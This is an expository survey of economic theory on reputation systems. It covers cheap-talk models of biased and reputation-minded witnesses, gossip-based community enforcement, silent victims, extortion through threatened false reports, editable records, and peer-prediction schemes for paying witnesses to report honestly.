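Once some well-meaning witnesses begin to hold back accusations, the incentive to hold back grows. Accusations look more suspicious because fewer of them come from well-meaning witnesses. Favourable reports become less informative, so giving a false one does less immediate harm. Morris proved that if the future matters enough, the only equilibrium is babbling, in which reports carry no information, even though the well-meaning witness and the audience want the same thing. He points out that this happens only when the current decision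 is relatively unimportant. A longer relationship doesn't reliably help. In an infinitely repeated version of the model, he found cases with no informative equilibrium even when well-meaning witnesses were extremely patient and hostile ones extremely impatient.

His result depends on several assumptions. Advisers must sometimes be mistaken and must be unable to prove later what they saw, since otherwise concern for reputation could keep them honest. The audience also has to suspect a bias in a particular direction. When the hostile type wants the opposite of what the audience wants, as in Sobel's model, telling the truth does not make a witness look hostile. An adviser who dislikes lying for its own sake is also less likely to hold back.

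Some witnesses worry more about looking incompetent than about looking biased. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, studied an expert who has no stake in the decision and only wants to appear well informed. The expert often does better by saying what everyone already expects than by reporting honestly, even though an evaluator later compares the report with what really happened.

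In their simplest case there are two possible states and two possible observations. An expert of ability t observes the true state with probability (1 + t)/2, and neither side knows t. If E is the average ability, the expert reports honestly only when the prior probability of each state lies between

(1 − E)/2 and (1 + E)/2.

The upper limit is also the average expert's chance of being right. Honesty therefore requires witnesses to be right at least as often as the more common kind of behaviour occurs. If 20% of actors defect, witnesses must be right at least 80% of the time. Suppose they are right only 75% of the time. A witness who seems to have seen a defection should put the probability that it happened at

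(0.2 × 0.75) / (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25), or about 43%.

When defection is rare and witnesses sometimes make mistakes, "the actor cooperated" can be the safer guess even after a witness sees an apparent defection. A witness who wants to be right will then report cooperation whatever it saw, and the audience, knowing this, learns nothing from the report. If only 5% of actors defect, witnesses must observe correctly more than 95% of the time before an apparent defection is more likely to be real than mistaken. Success can therefore undermine a reputation system of this kind, because the rarer defection becomes, the more a witness risks its standing by reporting a defection.

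Ottaviani and Sørensen proved that full honesty is impossible, except in special cases, when observations can take any value on a continuous scale. In their main examples, experts who expect the evaluator to take them at their word report values closer to the expected value than what they observed, because an extreme report suggests bad information. In a companion paper, *Professional Advice*, they found that experts send at most two distinct messages in equilibrium, however many are available, so an expert can credibly say which way the evidence points but not how strongly.

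In the 2006 model, adding competing experts makes no difference if their observations are independent given the truth and they are not in a winner-takes-all contest. If the evaluator takes reports as honest overall judgements, experts who know their own ability may exaggerate instead, because abler experts tend to hold more extreme views. Nobody gains from the lost information, and an expert whose payoff rises in proportion to its perceived ability has the same expected payoff whether it communicates well or badly.

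Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, tested these incentives in a laboratory. As the standard theory predicts, people reported truthfully more often when the state was more uncertain and when evaluators assumed reports were truthful, but other parts of their behaviour did not fit the theory.

### Honesty over the long run

An obvious way to deter lies is to believe a witness until it lies and then ignore it forever. Suppose a lie gains a witness 3 today, being believed is worth 1 in every later round, and the witness discounts each later round by a factor of d. Being believed in all later rounds is then worth d/(1 − d) today, so the witness stays honest if this is at least 3, which requires d to be at least 0.75. A patient enough witness will tell the truth, and the audience can make full use of its reports.

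Kivinen and Kuzmics argue that such a threat is hard to believe, because after a lie both sides would be better off forgiving it than continuing a relationship in which no information passes. They therefore consider only agreements in which the two sides would never both prefer to switch to another stage of the same agreement. In work first posted in 2025, they proved that the audience's payoff under any such agreement stays a fixed distance below its best possible payoff, however patient the two sides are.

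The audience does best by compromising with the witness. For instance, a witness who favours the actor can report the exact truth if the audience responds with slightly more trust than the actor deserves. If the witness lies, the audience treats it less generously for a time but still uses some of its information, so the audience has no reason to call off the punishment. The more biased the witness, the more the audience has to concede. Even when the bias is very large, the audience does better by compromising than by ignoring the witness.

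This result assumes that the audience can't get information from anyone else, like a minister who depends on one permanent official. It probably matters less in a marketplace with many witnesses, where the audience loses little by ignoring a known liar.

*A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020) examines whether patience is enough to secure such a reputation. In its model, a firm tells each new customer what quality it intends to supply. Customers can see whether the firm kept its earlier promises, and they think it may be a type that always keeps its word. In the paper's example, high quality is worth promising only in periods when it is cheap to produce. If it is cheap in half of all periods, a firm that customers always trusted would earn an average of 0.5.

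An honest firm may earn nothing if customers believe that dishonest firms are the most likely to promise high quality. It will then avoid making that promise, which confirms the belief. Morris's advisers avoid accusations for much the same reason. The problem disappears if the firm occasionally cannot choose its quality. Suppose it can supply only high quality in 1% of periods and only low quality in another 1%. Honest firms must then sometimes promise high quality, so the promise no longer proves dishonesty. Each time the firm keeps a promise that customers distrusted, they become noticeably more confident in the firm, so this can happen only a limited number of times. A sufficiently patient firm is therefore sure to earn an average of at least about 0.46.

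These promises are about the firm's own conduct, so the result applies to witnesses only by analogy. The analogy suggests that accusers would earn trust more easily if the audience knew that honest witnesses are sometimes forced to accuse, for instance because a rule requires them to report what they saw.

A long record of mostly accurate reports may also give a dishonest witness room to lie. In Pei (2020), *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost*, a patient sender always wants a favourable decision, and lying costs it an amount c that only the sender knows. Each receiver deals with the sender once but can see all its past messages and whether they were true. For a witness who praises actors, let p be the share of actors who deserve trust, which is below one half, and let c₁ be the highest lying cost the audience thinks possible. If a favourable decision is worth 1 and every possible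 lying cost is below 1, the most the witness can earn per round is close to

p[1 + (c₁ − c) / (2p + c₁(1 − 2p))].

When p = 0.3, 30% of actors deserve trust. If the audience knows that the witness's lying cost is zero, the witness can secure trust for at most that share of actors. If the audience thinks the lying cost might be as high as 0.5, a witness whose lying cost is actually zero can secure trust for about 49%. As c₁ approaches 1, this share approaches 60%. Half of the trusted actors are then undeserving, and if the audience loses as much by trusting a bad actor as it gains by trusting a good one, it does no better than by trusting nobody.

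The witness can keep this up because even scrupulous types sometimes lie in these equilibria, so one lie does not expose it. It loses credibility by lying, regains it with true reports and then lies again. Pei also shows that when the witness does as well as possible, no type chooses at random between truth and lies at every stage, so its honesty depends on its history. These results describe the best the witness can do, and other equilibria are worse for it.

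The audience may also think that some witnesses are ethical, meaning that they would lose more by lying than they could gain. If the audience also considers that a witness might be especially scrupulous, unscrupulous witnesses can end up gaining less. Moderately ethical witnesses can then do well by imitating the scrupulous type, so they lie less often, which makes the unscrupulous ones easier to identify.

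### When the truth never comes out

In all these models, the audience can eventually check what it heard. Morris's decision-maker and Ottaviani and Sørensen's evaluator see the true state, as do the audiences in Pei's model and in Kivinen and Kuzmics's. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei's customers see whether the firm kept its word. In the donation game, the donor and the recipient may be the only ones who ever know whether the donor helped.

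Partial checking makes honesty much harder to sustain. In the example where a lie gains 3 and being believed is worth 1 per round, if only a fifth of lies are discovered, the witness needs a d of at least 0.94 to stay honest, up from 0.75. If lies are never discovered, no amount of patience is enough. Delayed discovery also weakens the deterrent, since a witness can tell several lies before the audience discovers the first.

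When nobody can check accusations, honest accusers lose credibility as fast as liars do. In the opening example, one accusation raises the probability that the witness is hostile from 30% to 68%, and a second, against a different actor, raises it to 91%. An honest witness that happens to meet two defectors and reports both will look just as hostile, although one favourable report would have removed the suspicion. Victims who understand this have a good reason not to report.

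Some information can still get through. Kivinen and Kuzmics cite work by Aditya Kuvalekar, Elliot Lipnowski and João Ramos in which the audience sees only past messages and never learns whether they were true. Pei notes that this model is equivalent to a single conversation in which the sender can throw away a limited amount of money. In the repeated version, future credibility takes the place of money. A witness uses up some credibility whenever it sends the message it would most like the audience to believe, so it has a reason to save that message for the cases that matter most. But a witness that keeps meeting defectors could use up its credibility by reporting them truthfully.

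## Theory: cooperation when punishment depends on reports

An audience that believes a report still has to decide how to respond. In most reputation systems, agents stop dealing with anyone whom witnesses have credibly accused. The actor can therefore lose future business because of a report, which may give witnesses new reasons to lie or stay silent.

### Witnesses with nothing at stake

A standard method for keeping such witnesses honest is to arrange future rewards so that a witness earns the same whatever it reports about someone else. The witness then has no reason to lie, but it has no reason to tell the truth either, so the equilibrium holds only because the witness chooses honesty over other reports that would earn it just as much. *Communication and Community Enforcement* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2021) traces the method to papers published in 1998 by Olivier Compte and by Michihiro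 Kandori and Hitoshi Matsushima.

Suppose a witness expects to earn 10 in future whether or not it accuses an actor. If filing a report takes effort worth 0.01, the witness will stay silent about real defections. If it values seeing the actor suffer at 0.02, it will accuse the actor whether or not the actor defected. A slight dislike of lying would make the witness report truthfully, as long as it outweighed these other motives.

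### Gossip in a large population

Sugaya and Wolitzky used this method to show that large groups need gossip to cooperate. In their model, agents meet in random pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns more than 1 and the cooperator takes a loss. Each agent has a small, independent chance of being a type that always defects. Agents recognise one another and remember past partners, but rarely meet the same one twice.

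Earlier models sustained cooperation without communication through contagion, in which an agent that sees one defection starts defecting against everyone. This works if every agent is rational, but in a group of a million where 1% always defect, contagion would begin in the first round. *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020), a companion paper, proved that no other strategy sustains cooperation in a large anonymous group if the number of permanent defectors is unpredictable. An agent refrains from acting like a permanent defector only if one more defector would noticeably reduce cooperation across the group, and in a large group one more has little effect.

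Punishment therefore has to target individuals, so agents must learn who defected. Without talk, they can learn this only from one another's actions, and each action conveys only one bit, cooperate or defect. The number of bits needed to track N agents, and therefore the number of rounds, is proportional to N. In a group of a million, punishment would come far too late, because even with a discount factor d of 0.999, a payoff 10,000 rounds away is worth less than a ten-thousandth of the same payoff now. Sugaya and Wolitzky proved that average payoffs fall to the level of universal defection as (1 − d)N grows without limit.

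Conversation changes this because agents can share news about many others in one meeting. Suppose each agent keeps a blacklist of those it believes have defected against a rational partner, shares the list at every meeting and defects against everyone on it. The number of agents who know about a defection can almost double each round at first, so news can reach a million agents in little more than 20 rounds if few meetings are wasted. Even if it takes 100 rounds, a payoff that far away keeps 90% of its value when d is 0.999. Cooperation is now possible as long as (1 − d) log N is close to zero, which allows far larger groups. The number of possible messages must also grow exponentially with the population, so that one message can label a sizeable share of its members good or bad.

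The blacklist strategy is only approximately an equilibrium. If an agent learns that almost everyone else is a permanent defector, it has little reason to cooperate with the few who aren't, since it will hardly ever meet them again. Agents may also defect because they worry that others have reached this conclusion. Sugaya and Wolitzky therefore built a more complicated equilibrium in which all agents cooperate in the first round, pool what they saw, and keep cooperating only if enough of them cooperated in that round.

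Witnesses in this equilibrium report truthfully for several reasons. Suppose Mara defects against Noah.

- Noah tells his later partners, and everyone who passes the story on adds the names of those it came through.
- When others judge Mara, they use only versions that did not pass through her, so she cannot suppress or change the story.
- If someone else along the way alters it, the audience can rely on versions that reached it without that person.
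- Mara also saw what Noah did, so others can judge his behaviour without relying on his own account.
- Noah's future payoff depends on what others learn about him, and Mara's punishment neither raises nor lowers it.

The last point is the method from 1998. Noah could invent a defection by Mara without losing anything, but he doesn't because he would gain nothing. The argument covers only one liar at a time, so it doesn't rule out lies by a group that agrees on a story.

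Sugaya and Wolitzky describe their permanent defectors as selfish but not malevolent. Such agents lie only to get partners to cooperate with them, and the proof would be harder if they wanted to hurt others. Sugaya and Wolitzky leave open what happens when some agents are dishonest or malicious as witnesses, and not just as partners.

### Victims who keep quiet

Noah loses nothing by reporting Mara. But Ali and Miller (2016), in *Ostracism and Forgiveness*, found that a victim can do better by hiding the offence and cheating someone else than by reporting it.

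Their example has three agents, Ann, Bob and Carol. Each pair meets at random times, and the third agent sees neither the meeting nor what happens in it. At a meeting, each partner chooses a level of effort a, which lowers its own payoff by a² and raises the other's by a + a². If both choose a, each gains a. If one makes no effort while its partner chooses a, it gains a + a². Higher effort therefore increases both the value of cooperation and the temptation to cheat.

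Suppose that all future meetings with one partner are together worth as much as one meeting today. If each pair relies only on its own relationship, an agent gains an extra a² by shirking and loses future meetings worth a. The highest effort the pair can sustain is therefore 1. Ali and Miller's formulas give these limits for different kinds of enforcement:

| Enforcement | Highest sustainable effort |
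|---|---|
| Each pair punishes only its own cheats | 1 |
| Permanent ostracism, and everyone must disclose everything | 2 |
| Permanent ostracism, and victims always report but cheats can hide what they did | 1.25 |
| Permanent ostracism, and victims choose whether to report | 1 |

The last line follows from Bob's incentives after Ann has cheated him. Suppose the usual effort is 1.25, and Bob meets Carol, who doesn't know that Ann cheated. If he tells her, both will shun Ann forever. Ann can then no longer punish either of them, so Bob and Carol can sustain an effort of at most 1 with each other. Bob gains 1 today and another 1 from future meetings, for a total of 2. If he says nothing, Carol will put in 1.25, and he can shirk and gain 1.25 + 1.25², or about 2.8. Bob will tell the truth only if the usual effort is no higher than 1, which each pair could have sustained without any gossip.

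Bob keeps quiet because his report would also reveal that he has less to lose than Carol thinks, not because he wants to protect Ann or fears her. Ali and Miller proved that the same limit applies to permanent ostracism in a group of any size. In their model, witnesses can hide meetings but cannot invent or distort them. If witnesses could also lie, they would have more ways to exploit one another, so the limit would still hold.

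Forgiveness gives Bob a reason to speak, because if Ann will eventually return, he can expect to meet her again, and he will lose some of those meetings if he cheats Carol and has to wait for forgiveness himself. Ali and Miller showed that temporary ostracism does better than permanent ostracism if agents are patient enough or the group is large enough. With the numbers above, their proof requires at least four agents. Each offender returns at a separate random time. If all offenders returned at once, temporary ostracism would do no better than separate pairs, because a new cheat would return as soon as the old one did. In a three-agent version, offenders earn their way back by working while their partner shirks, which supports still more cooperation.

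Ali and Miller also considered rewards for whistleblowers. These can raise cooperation in some settings, but in symmetric games an agent still can't earn more from a partner than under the best arrangement between the two of them alone.

Public meeting times work better because, if Carol knows that Ann and Bob met, Bob's silence about the meeting will look suspicious, and the unravelling argument for hidden evidence applies. Partners could make their meetings known by signing a time-stamped note before they deal with each other and filing it in a public register. But the register helps only if they can also prove what happened at the meeting, since otherwise Ann and Bob will both say that it went well.

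A group might instead ask Ann and Bob to announce publicly, at the same moment, whether either of them cheated. If each expects the other to confess, neither can keep the secret, so each is again indifferent and may as well tell the truth. But both would prefer the secret to stay hidden, and they would both hide it if they spoke in turn or if revealing it carried even a tiny penalty.

Ali and Miller's result is consistent with Sugaya and Wolitzky's because they address different questions. Sugaya and Wolitzky fixed the stakes and asked what agents can achieve when they become very patient relative to the time gossip takes to spread, whereas Ali and Miller fixed the agents' patience and asked how high the stakes can go. Silent victims might therefore cause little trouble in a community with modest stakes and fast gossip, but they probably would cause trouble in one that relies on gossip to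 support larger deals than two partners could manage alone.

### Paying to avoid a false report

A witness can also profit without sending a report, by threatening to report a partner falsely. Barron and Guo (2020) studied this kind of extortion in *The Use and Misuse of Coordinated Punishments*.

Suppose a client hires a series of contractors, each for one job. Effort e is worth e to the client and costs the contractor e²/2. The ideal effort is 1, which costs the contractor 0.5. The client pays afterwards, and only the two of them know what happened, but the contractor can post a message that all later contractors will read. If contractors honestly report clients who don't pay for good work, and later contractors refuse to work for such clients, a client whose d is at least 0.5 will pay each contractor the 0.5. Every contractor then works, and the client earns 0.5 per job.

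Now suppose a contractor does nothing and then demands 0.49, threatening to report the client for non-payment if it refuses. The client was willing to pay 0.5 to avoid exactly that report, so it pays. The contractor makes 0.49, whereas an honest contractor only covers its costs, so every contractor will want to do the same. But if no contractor will ever work, the client has no future business to protect, and the threat stops working. Barron and Guo proved that every equilibrium then has no effort and no pay.

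Their model assumes that contractors carry out their threats. This is plausible for a contractor who will never see the client again and so loses nothing by posting the accusation. Barron and Guo reached similar conclusions when the two sides bargain over the report, and when agents like to keep their word or return favours and injuries. Agents with a strict preference for telling the truth would not extort anyone.

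Barron and Guo define a witness's leverage as the largest punishment it can trigger. In the example, a contractor has the same leverage whether it worked or not, so it has no reason to work. Cooperation can return only if working gives the contractor more leverage than shirking.

Investigating the accuser can do this. Suppose an inspection finds that the contractor did its job with probability 0.1 + 0.8e, and later contractors ignore any complaint from someone who failed the inspection. Barron and Guo's formulas then give the following results for the arrangement that suits the client best:

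| | Contractor's effort | Client's gain per job |
|---|---|---|
| No extortion | 1 | 0.50 |
| Extortion, no inspection | 0 | 0 |
| Extortion, with inspection | 0.44 | 0.19 |

A contractor that does nothing still passes the inspection a tenth of the time, so it can extort about 0.05. To make working more attractive than this, the client has to leave the contractor with about 0.15 after its costs and be more patient than before, with a d of at least 0.74. In a 2019 draft of the paper, Barron and Guo found that perfect information about effort removes extortion, and noted that contractors prefer a flawed inspection because it leaves them with more profit.

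Investigating the accused usually does not help. Bank records might prove that the client paid nothing, but they can't show whether the contractor had earned anything. If later contractors punish every client who didn't pay, a contractor who shirked can still demand money. Image scoring has a similar flaw because it ignores whom a donor refused to help. Barron and Guo found an exception in which imperfect evidence leaves the client exactly indifferent between a higher and a lower payment, so the client can pay contractors who worked more than those who shirked. This requires evidence whose accuracy varies with the payment in a particular way, and later contractors sometimes punish clients who did nothing wrong.

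A continuing relationship can also protect the client, because the client can expect better relations with the contractor after refusing a shirker's demand. Good relations can reward a contractor for working and a client for paying what it owes. If good relations are worth 0.1 more to each side than bad ones, a patient client can get contractors to bear effort costs of up to 0.3. Weak relationships offer little protection. Barron and Guo cite a General Motors plant in Fremont, California, where workers in the 1980s got away with absenteeism and taking drugs at work by threatening to file formal grievances.

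Online reviews have created the same opportunity. Barron and Guo describe a network of Airbnb hosts who switched guests' accommodation at the last minute and wrote scathing reviews of those who complained, which discouraged guests from asking for refunds. They suggest that Airbnb should investigate what both hosts and guests did, and give a host's negative review more weight when the host seems to have kept their side of the deal.

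### Records that agents can edit

In the models so far, agents could influence what others say about them but could not change the record afterwards. In practice, some restaurants bribe customers to delete bad reviews, and a business can write good reviews of itself. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2025) studies agents who can erase marks from their own records or add new ones. New partners see the edited record but not how long the agent has been active.

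In every equilibrium of this model, agents who live long enough almost never cooperate. An agent that can erase marks can always keep its present record by deleting whatever is new, so its prospects never get worse. It will cooperate only if doing so improves its prospects enough to make up for what it gives up. Because its prospects can improve only so far, cooperation can be worthwhile only a limited number of times.

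In one version of the donation game, both partners decide at the same time whether to give, and giving costs 1 and provides a benefit of 3. If d is 0.9, Pei's formula implies that an agent will cooperate at most 27 times on average, however long it lives. An agent that lives for 10,000 rounds would therefore cooperate in fewer than 0.3% of them on average.

A similar problem arises in reverse when agents can add marks to their own records. An agent can award itself today any praise it might earn later, so its prospects can never improve, and it will cooperate only to avoid a large fall in them. If records sometimes contain mistakes, cooperators suffer such falls too, and after a limited number of them their prospects can no longer fall far enough to motivate cooperation. With error-free records, full cooperation is possible because partners can ignore all praise and shun anyone with a single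 bad mark.

Agents with moderately long lives can sustain some cooperation in certain games. For example, when agents can erase marks, newcomers may cooperate with established agents until they become established themselves, and then stop. This arrangement fails if agents live too long, because established agents then outnumber newcomers and have too few of them to exploit.

The donation game is not one of these games. An agent with the best possible record has nothing more to gain by giving, so it never gives. Others must give to this agent more often than to anyone else, or its record would not be worth earning. But a donor loses the same amount whoever receives the donation, so donors can favour this agent only if they are indifferent between giving and refusing. Pei showed that when an agent's record depends only on its own actions, this kind of cooperation disappears once agents have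 slight private differences in their payoffs.

Pei found that long-lived agents rarely cooperate if they can edit their records often enough, even if some attempts to edit fail. Donors would avoid this problem if they could see only a copy of the record that a trustworthy party keeps and the agents cannot alter, but that party must still get its information from witnesses.

### Accusers who fear retaliation

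An organisation may be reluctant to punish anyone on one person's word, so it may wait for several accusations and consider them together. Suppose a judge punishes only when at least 90% sure of guilt, and thinks there is an 80% chance that a manager committed each of two independent offences. Neither charge meets the threshold on its own, but the chance that the manager committed at least one of the offences is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2, or 96%. Some legal scholars have argued for pooling charges in this way.

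Pei and Strulovici (2021), in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, point out that this calculation takes the quality of the accusations for granted. In their model, an actor has two opportunities to commit an offence, each with a different witness. Witnesses want to see offenders punished, but some also have a grudge against the actor or a reason to protect it. Accusing the actor risks retaliation, and it harms the witness more if the actor escapes punishment. The punishment is large compared with the actor's gain from an offence.

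If the judge punishes only when both witnesses accuse, an actor that has already committed one offence takes a much greater risk by committing another, so it commits at most one. This is an advantage of pooling, but it also means that a witness who sees an offence knows that the other witness did not. The victim should therefore expect to be the only accuser, while a witness who saw nothing has more reason to expect the other to accuse.

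For example, suppose 80% of actors commit one offence each, and only one of two witnesses, equally likely to be either, sees it. Witnesses accuse half the time if they see an offence and 30% of the time if they don't. When a witness has seen an offence, the other has not, so the chance that the other also accuses is 30%. When a witness has seen nothing, there is a two-thirds chance that the other saw an offence, so the chance that the other accuses is about 43%. Fear of retaliation therefore discourages true accusations more than false ones.

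As witnesses respond to these odds, true and false accusations become almost equally common. Suppose the judge also requires that at most 20% of those punished be innocent. If accusations carry almost no information, the judge can meet this standard only when about 80% of actors are guilty, which is close to the offence rate Pei and Strulovici found for the rule requiring two accusers. A harsher punishment can't reduce the rate to zero, because if it deterred everyone, the judge would have no reason to believe any accusation, nobody would be punished, and actors would again gain from offending.

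The alternative is to judge each charge separately, so that each accusation adds the same amount to the chance of punishment. Witnesses then depend less on one another, and their accusations are more informative. Some actors commit both offences, but fewer offend at all. If very few witnesses have a motive to lie, the expected number of offences can approach zero. Pei and Strulovici found that separate judgment leads to fewer offences than requiring two accusers when false accusers are rare and the judge can tolerate more wrongful punishments. The reverse is true when false accusers are common or the judge must be stricter about mistakes.

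### How severe, lasting and automatic a sanction should be

A more severe sanction deters more defections when witnesses always tell the truth, but it also makes a false report more valuable to an extortionist. Barron and Guo considered how severe the sanction should be when only some agents extort. In the contractor example, if 20% of contractors would extort, the client does best when it loses 0.32 from a bad report instead of 0.5. Honest contractors then reduce their effort from 1 to 0.8. If half of all contractors would extort, the best sanction is only 0.125, and a sanction of 0.5 would leave the client with no profit. Barron and Guo also expect extortionists to prefer platforms that punish harshly based on reports and don't guard against misuse.

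A smaller punishment may also make accusers more credible. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019), an earlier version of their work, lists it among the remedies for uninformative accusations. But if sanctions were as light as possible, agents would gain from defecting even if every report were true. The right level depends on how many witnesses are likely to misuse a sanction, which the operators of a new reputation system may not know.

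Permanent exclusion can also lower the detection rate, because victims in Ali and Miller's model may stop reporting when exclusion is permanent. If detection and false accusation rates were fixed, permanent exclusion could sustain cooperation where a sanction that lets agents repair their standing could not. But a community that relies on victims' reports has a reason to let offenders return, even if it doesn't care about their welfare. *Exclusion and Reintegration in a Social Dilemma*, an experiment by Solda and Villeval, found that longer exclusion did more to improve cooperation after people returned, but only when group members had not chosen its length. When they chose it by vote, the advantage was smaller and quicker readmission limited retaliation.

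Automatic sanctions are hardest to justify when a single unverified message can trigger them, because a shirker then has as much leverage as an honest worker. Requiring a second accuser makes extortion harder for an agent acting alone, but it may also discourage a victim from reporting if it expects to be the only accuser. Checking whether the accuser kept its side of the deal avoids both problems, at least where this can be checked. The accused then has a reason to fabricate evidence against the accuser, so Barron and Guo warn that the accused must not be able to influence the investigation.

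## Theory: paying for honest reports when nobody can check them

Many dealings leave no evidence for an investigator to examine, but the operator of a reputation system can still compare witnesses' reports with one another and pay each witness according to the result. This method, called peer prediction, aims to make honest reports earn strictly more than false ones. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's equilibrium, by contrast, witnesses told the truth because lying earned them nothing extra.

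### Turning a report into a forecast

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) set out the original method in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*. A witness reports only what it saw. The operator uses this report to forecast what another witness, the peer, will report, and pays the first witness according to how well the forecast matches the peer's actual report.

The payment follows a proper scoring rule, a formula under which a forecaster earns most on average by stating its real probabilities. Under the quadratic rule, a forecast that gives "good" a probability of p earns

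2 × (the probability it gave to what the peer reports) − [p² + (1 − p)²].

Suppose a seller is equally likely to be good or bad, and each witness independently sees the truth 80% of the time. If a witness sees "good", the chance that its peer also saw "good" is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. If it sees "bad", the chance that its peer saw "good" is 0.32. The operator turns a report of "good" into a forecast of 0.68 and pays the witness 0.795 if the peer reports "good" and 0.075 if the peer reports "bad". If the peer is honest, a witness who saw "good" expects to earn 0.565 by reporting "good" and 0.306 by reporting "bad".

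In this symmetrical example, the rule simply rewards agreement. Paying for agreement fails when one kind of behaviour is much more common than the other. In the earlier case, 20% of actors defect and witnesses are right 75% of the time. A witness who sees an apparent defection still expects its peer to report cooperation with probability 0.54, so paying for agreement would lead it to hide what it saw. Peer prediction treats a report of defection as a forecast that the peer will report defection with probability 0.46, and a report of cooperation as a forecast that the peer will report defection with probability 0.29. The first forecast matches what the witness believes, so the witness earns 0.50 on average by reporting the defection and 0.44 by hiding it. The expert in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, who wants only to look well informed, would hide the defection.

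To calculate these forecasts, the operator has to know how common defection is and how often witnesses err. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating both from past ratings, but this works only if those ratings were mostly honest.

### Outweighing a gain from lying

In the seller example, a lie costs the witness 0.565 − 0.306, or about 0.26. If the witness would gain 1 from the lie outside the system, the operator must multiply all payments by about 3.9 to offset that gain. Miller and colleagues show that this is always possible in principle, because honesty remains the best response to an honest peer when a proper scoring rule is multiplied by a positive constant.

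With two possible reports, the expected cost of a lie under the quadratic rule is 2(p − p′)², where p and p′ are the forecasts that the two reports produce. In the example with 20% defectors, this cost is only 0.06, and the multiplier rises to about 16. Payments must therefore be largest where defections are rare and witnesses are unreliable.

The operator usually can't tell which witnesses have something to gain by lying, so it has to offer everyone payments large enough for the most tempted. In the easier example, if a seller would gain 10,000 by driving out a competitor, a witness would have to earn about 28,000 more for agreeing with its peer than for disagreeing. An honest witness disagrees with its peer 32% of the time, so each report would be a large gamble. Miller and colleagues note that risk-averse witnesses may no longer report honestly, and suggest averaging each witness's score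 over many peers or paying in lottery tickets. Neither solution provides the money for the payments, and payments won't keep a witness honest if it has enough at stake outside the system.

Later work mostly assumes that reporters have no outside incentive to lie. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, state that their theory excludes cases such as a reviewer who misreports a restaurant's quality to bring it more business.

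### When everyone says the same thing

Honesty is an equilibrium under peer prediction, but so are some useless ways of reporting. If every witness always says "good", each earns 0.795, compared with 0.565 when all are honest. A witness who says "bad" when the others say "good" earns only 0.075. This is a babbling equilibrium, and it also saves witnesses the effort of looking. Shnayder and colleagues warn that such payments could corrupt people who would otherwise have told the truth.

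Miller and colleagues show how to fund each witness's payment from another witness, so that payments add up to zero and witnesses can't profit as a group by colluding. This removes the bonus for all saying "good", but a witness surrounded by people who always say "good" still loses money by contradicting them. Kong, Ligett and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, adjusted the scoring so that witnesses earn more in the honest equilibrium than in any other. Their method still needs an operator who knows how witnesses' observations are related.

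*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) identifies two ways to manage without this knowledge. The operator can compare witnesses' reports about several actors or ask witnesses what they expect others to report.

### Comparing reports about several actors

*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) introduced a rule that compares reports across tasks. Suppose Ida and Omar have both dealt with seller X, while only Ida has dealt with Y and only Omar with Z. Each earns 1 if their reports on X agree, and loses 1 if Ida's report on Y agrees with Omar's report on Z. Neither knows in advance which sellers the operator will use for each comparison.

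If both are honest, they agree about X with probability 0.68 and agree by chance about Y and Z with probability 0.5, so each expects to earn 0.18. If both always say "good", they agree in both comparisons, so they earn nothing. A witness who always says "good" while the other is honest also expects to earn nothing. Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that, for two positively correlated observations, the only strategy that earns as much as honesty is for both to swap "good" and "bad" every time, which they have little reason to do.

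Star ratings are harder because a witness who thinks a seller deserves one star has reason to expect that others will give one or two. If two witnesses both report one star whenever they think the seller deserves one or two, they agree more often and earn more than they would by being honest. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 peer assessments by students in 17 online courses. The condition that makes the simple rule safe held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and for none with more.

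Their alternative, the Correlated Agreement mechanism, treats two ratings as agreeing if they occur together more often than chance would predict. A three-star report can therefore agree with a four-star one. No combination of strategies pays more than honesty, and a witness who ignores what they saw earns strictly less. The operator needs to know only which ratings agree, and can estimate this from many reports. But if two ratings agree with the same set of ratings, a witness earns the same by giving either. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) gives the absence of such duplicates as the condition under which honesty is strictly best.

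### Asking witnesses what others will say

Prelec (2004) proposed the Bayesian truth serum in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*. Each witness reports what it saw and predicts what proportion of other witnesses will give each answer. Witnesses are rewarded for answers that turn out to be more common than they collectively predicted. They are also rewarded for accurate predictions, which gives them a reason to predict carefully.

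This works because people who have seen something tend to think it is more common than others do. In the example with 20% defectors, witnesses who saw a defection predict that 46% of witnesses will report one, and the rest predict 29%. If the actor really defected, 75% of witnesses report it, more than the 42% they predict on average. If the actor cooperated, 25% mistakenly report a defection, fewer than the 33% they predict on average. In both cases, the true answer is more common than predicted.

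A witness who sees a defection still thinks the actor probably cooperated and that most witnesses will report cooperation. Under Prelec's logarithmic formula, it nevertheless expects a score of about 0.11 for reporting a defection and −0.29 for reporting cooperation. If the actor did defect, reports of defection will be more common than witnesses predicted and will earn a high score, which more than makes up for the smaller loss if the witness was mistaken.

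The operator doesn't need to know the defection rate or the witnesses' accuracy, but the original version guarantees an honest equilibrium only with infinitely many witnesses. Jens Witkowski and David Parkes developed a version for small groups. It takes one witness's prediction, raises or lowers it based on a second witness's report, and pays the second witness according to how well the adjusted figure predicts a third witness's report. Shnayder and colleagues doubt that such systems will be popular, because people reason poorly about probabilities and the questions are awkward to ask. These problems may matter less for software agents.

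### Agreeing on something cheaper than the truth

The multi-task rule assumes that witnesses have nothing in common except what they learned from their dealings. In practice they also know a seller's name, prices and existing ratings. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) showed in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that witnesses can use such features to coordinate their reports.

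Suppose half of all sellers have names in the first half of the alphabet, and every witness calls those sellers "good" and the rest "bad". Ida's and Omar's reports on X then always match, and their reports on Y and Z match half the time, so each earns 0.5 instead of the 0.18 they would earn by being honest. They also avoid the effort of judging the seller.

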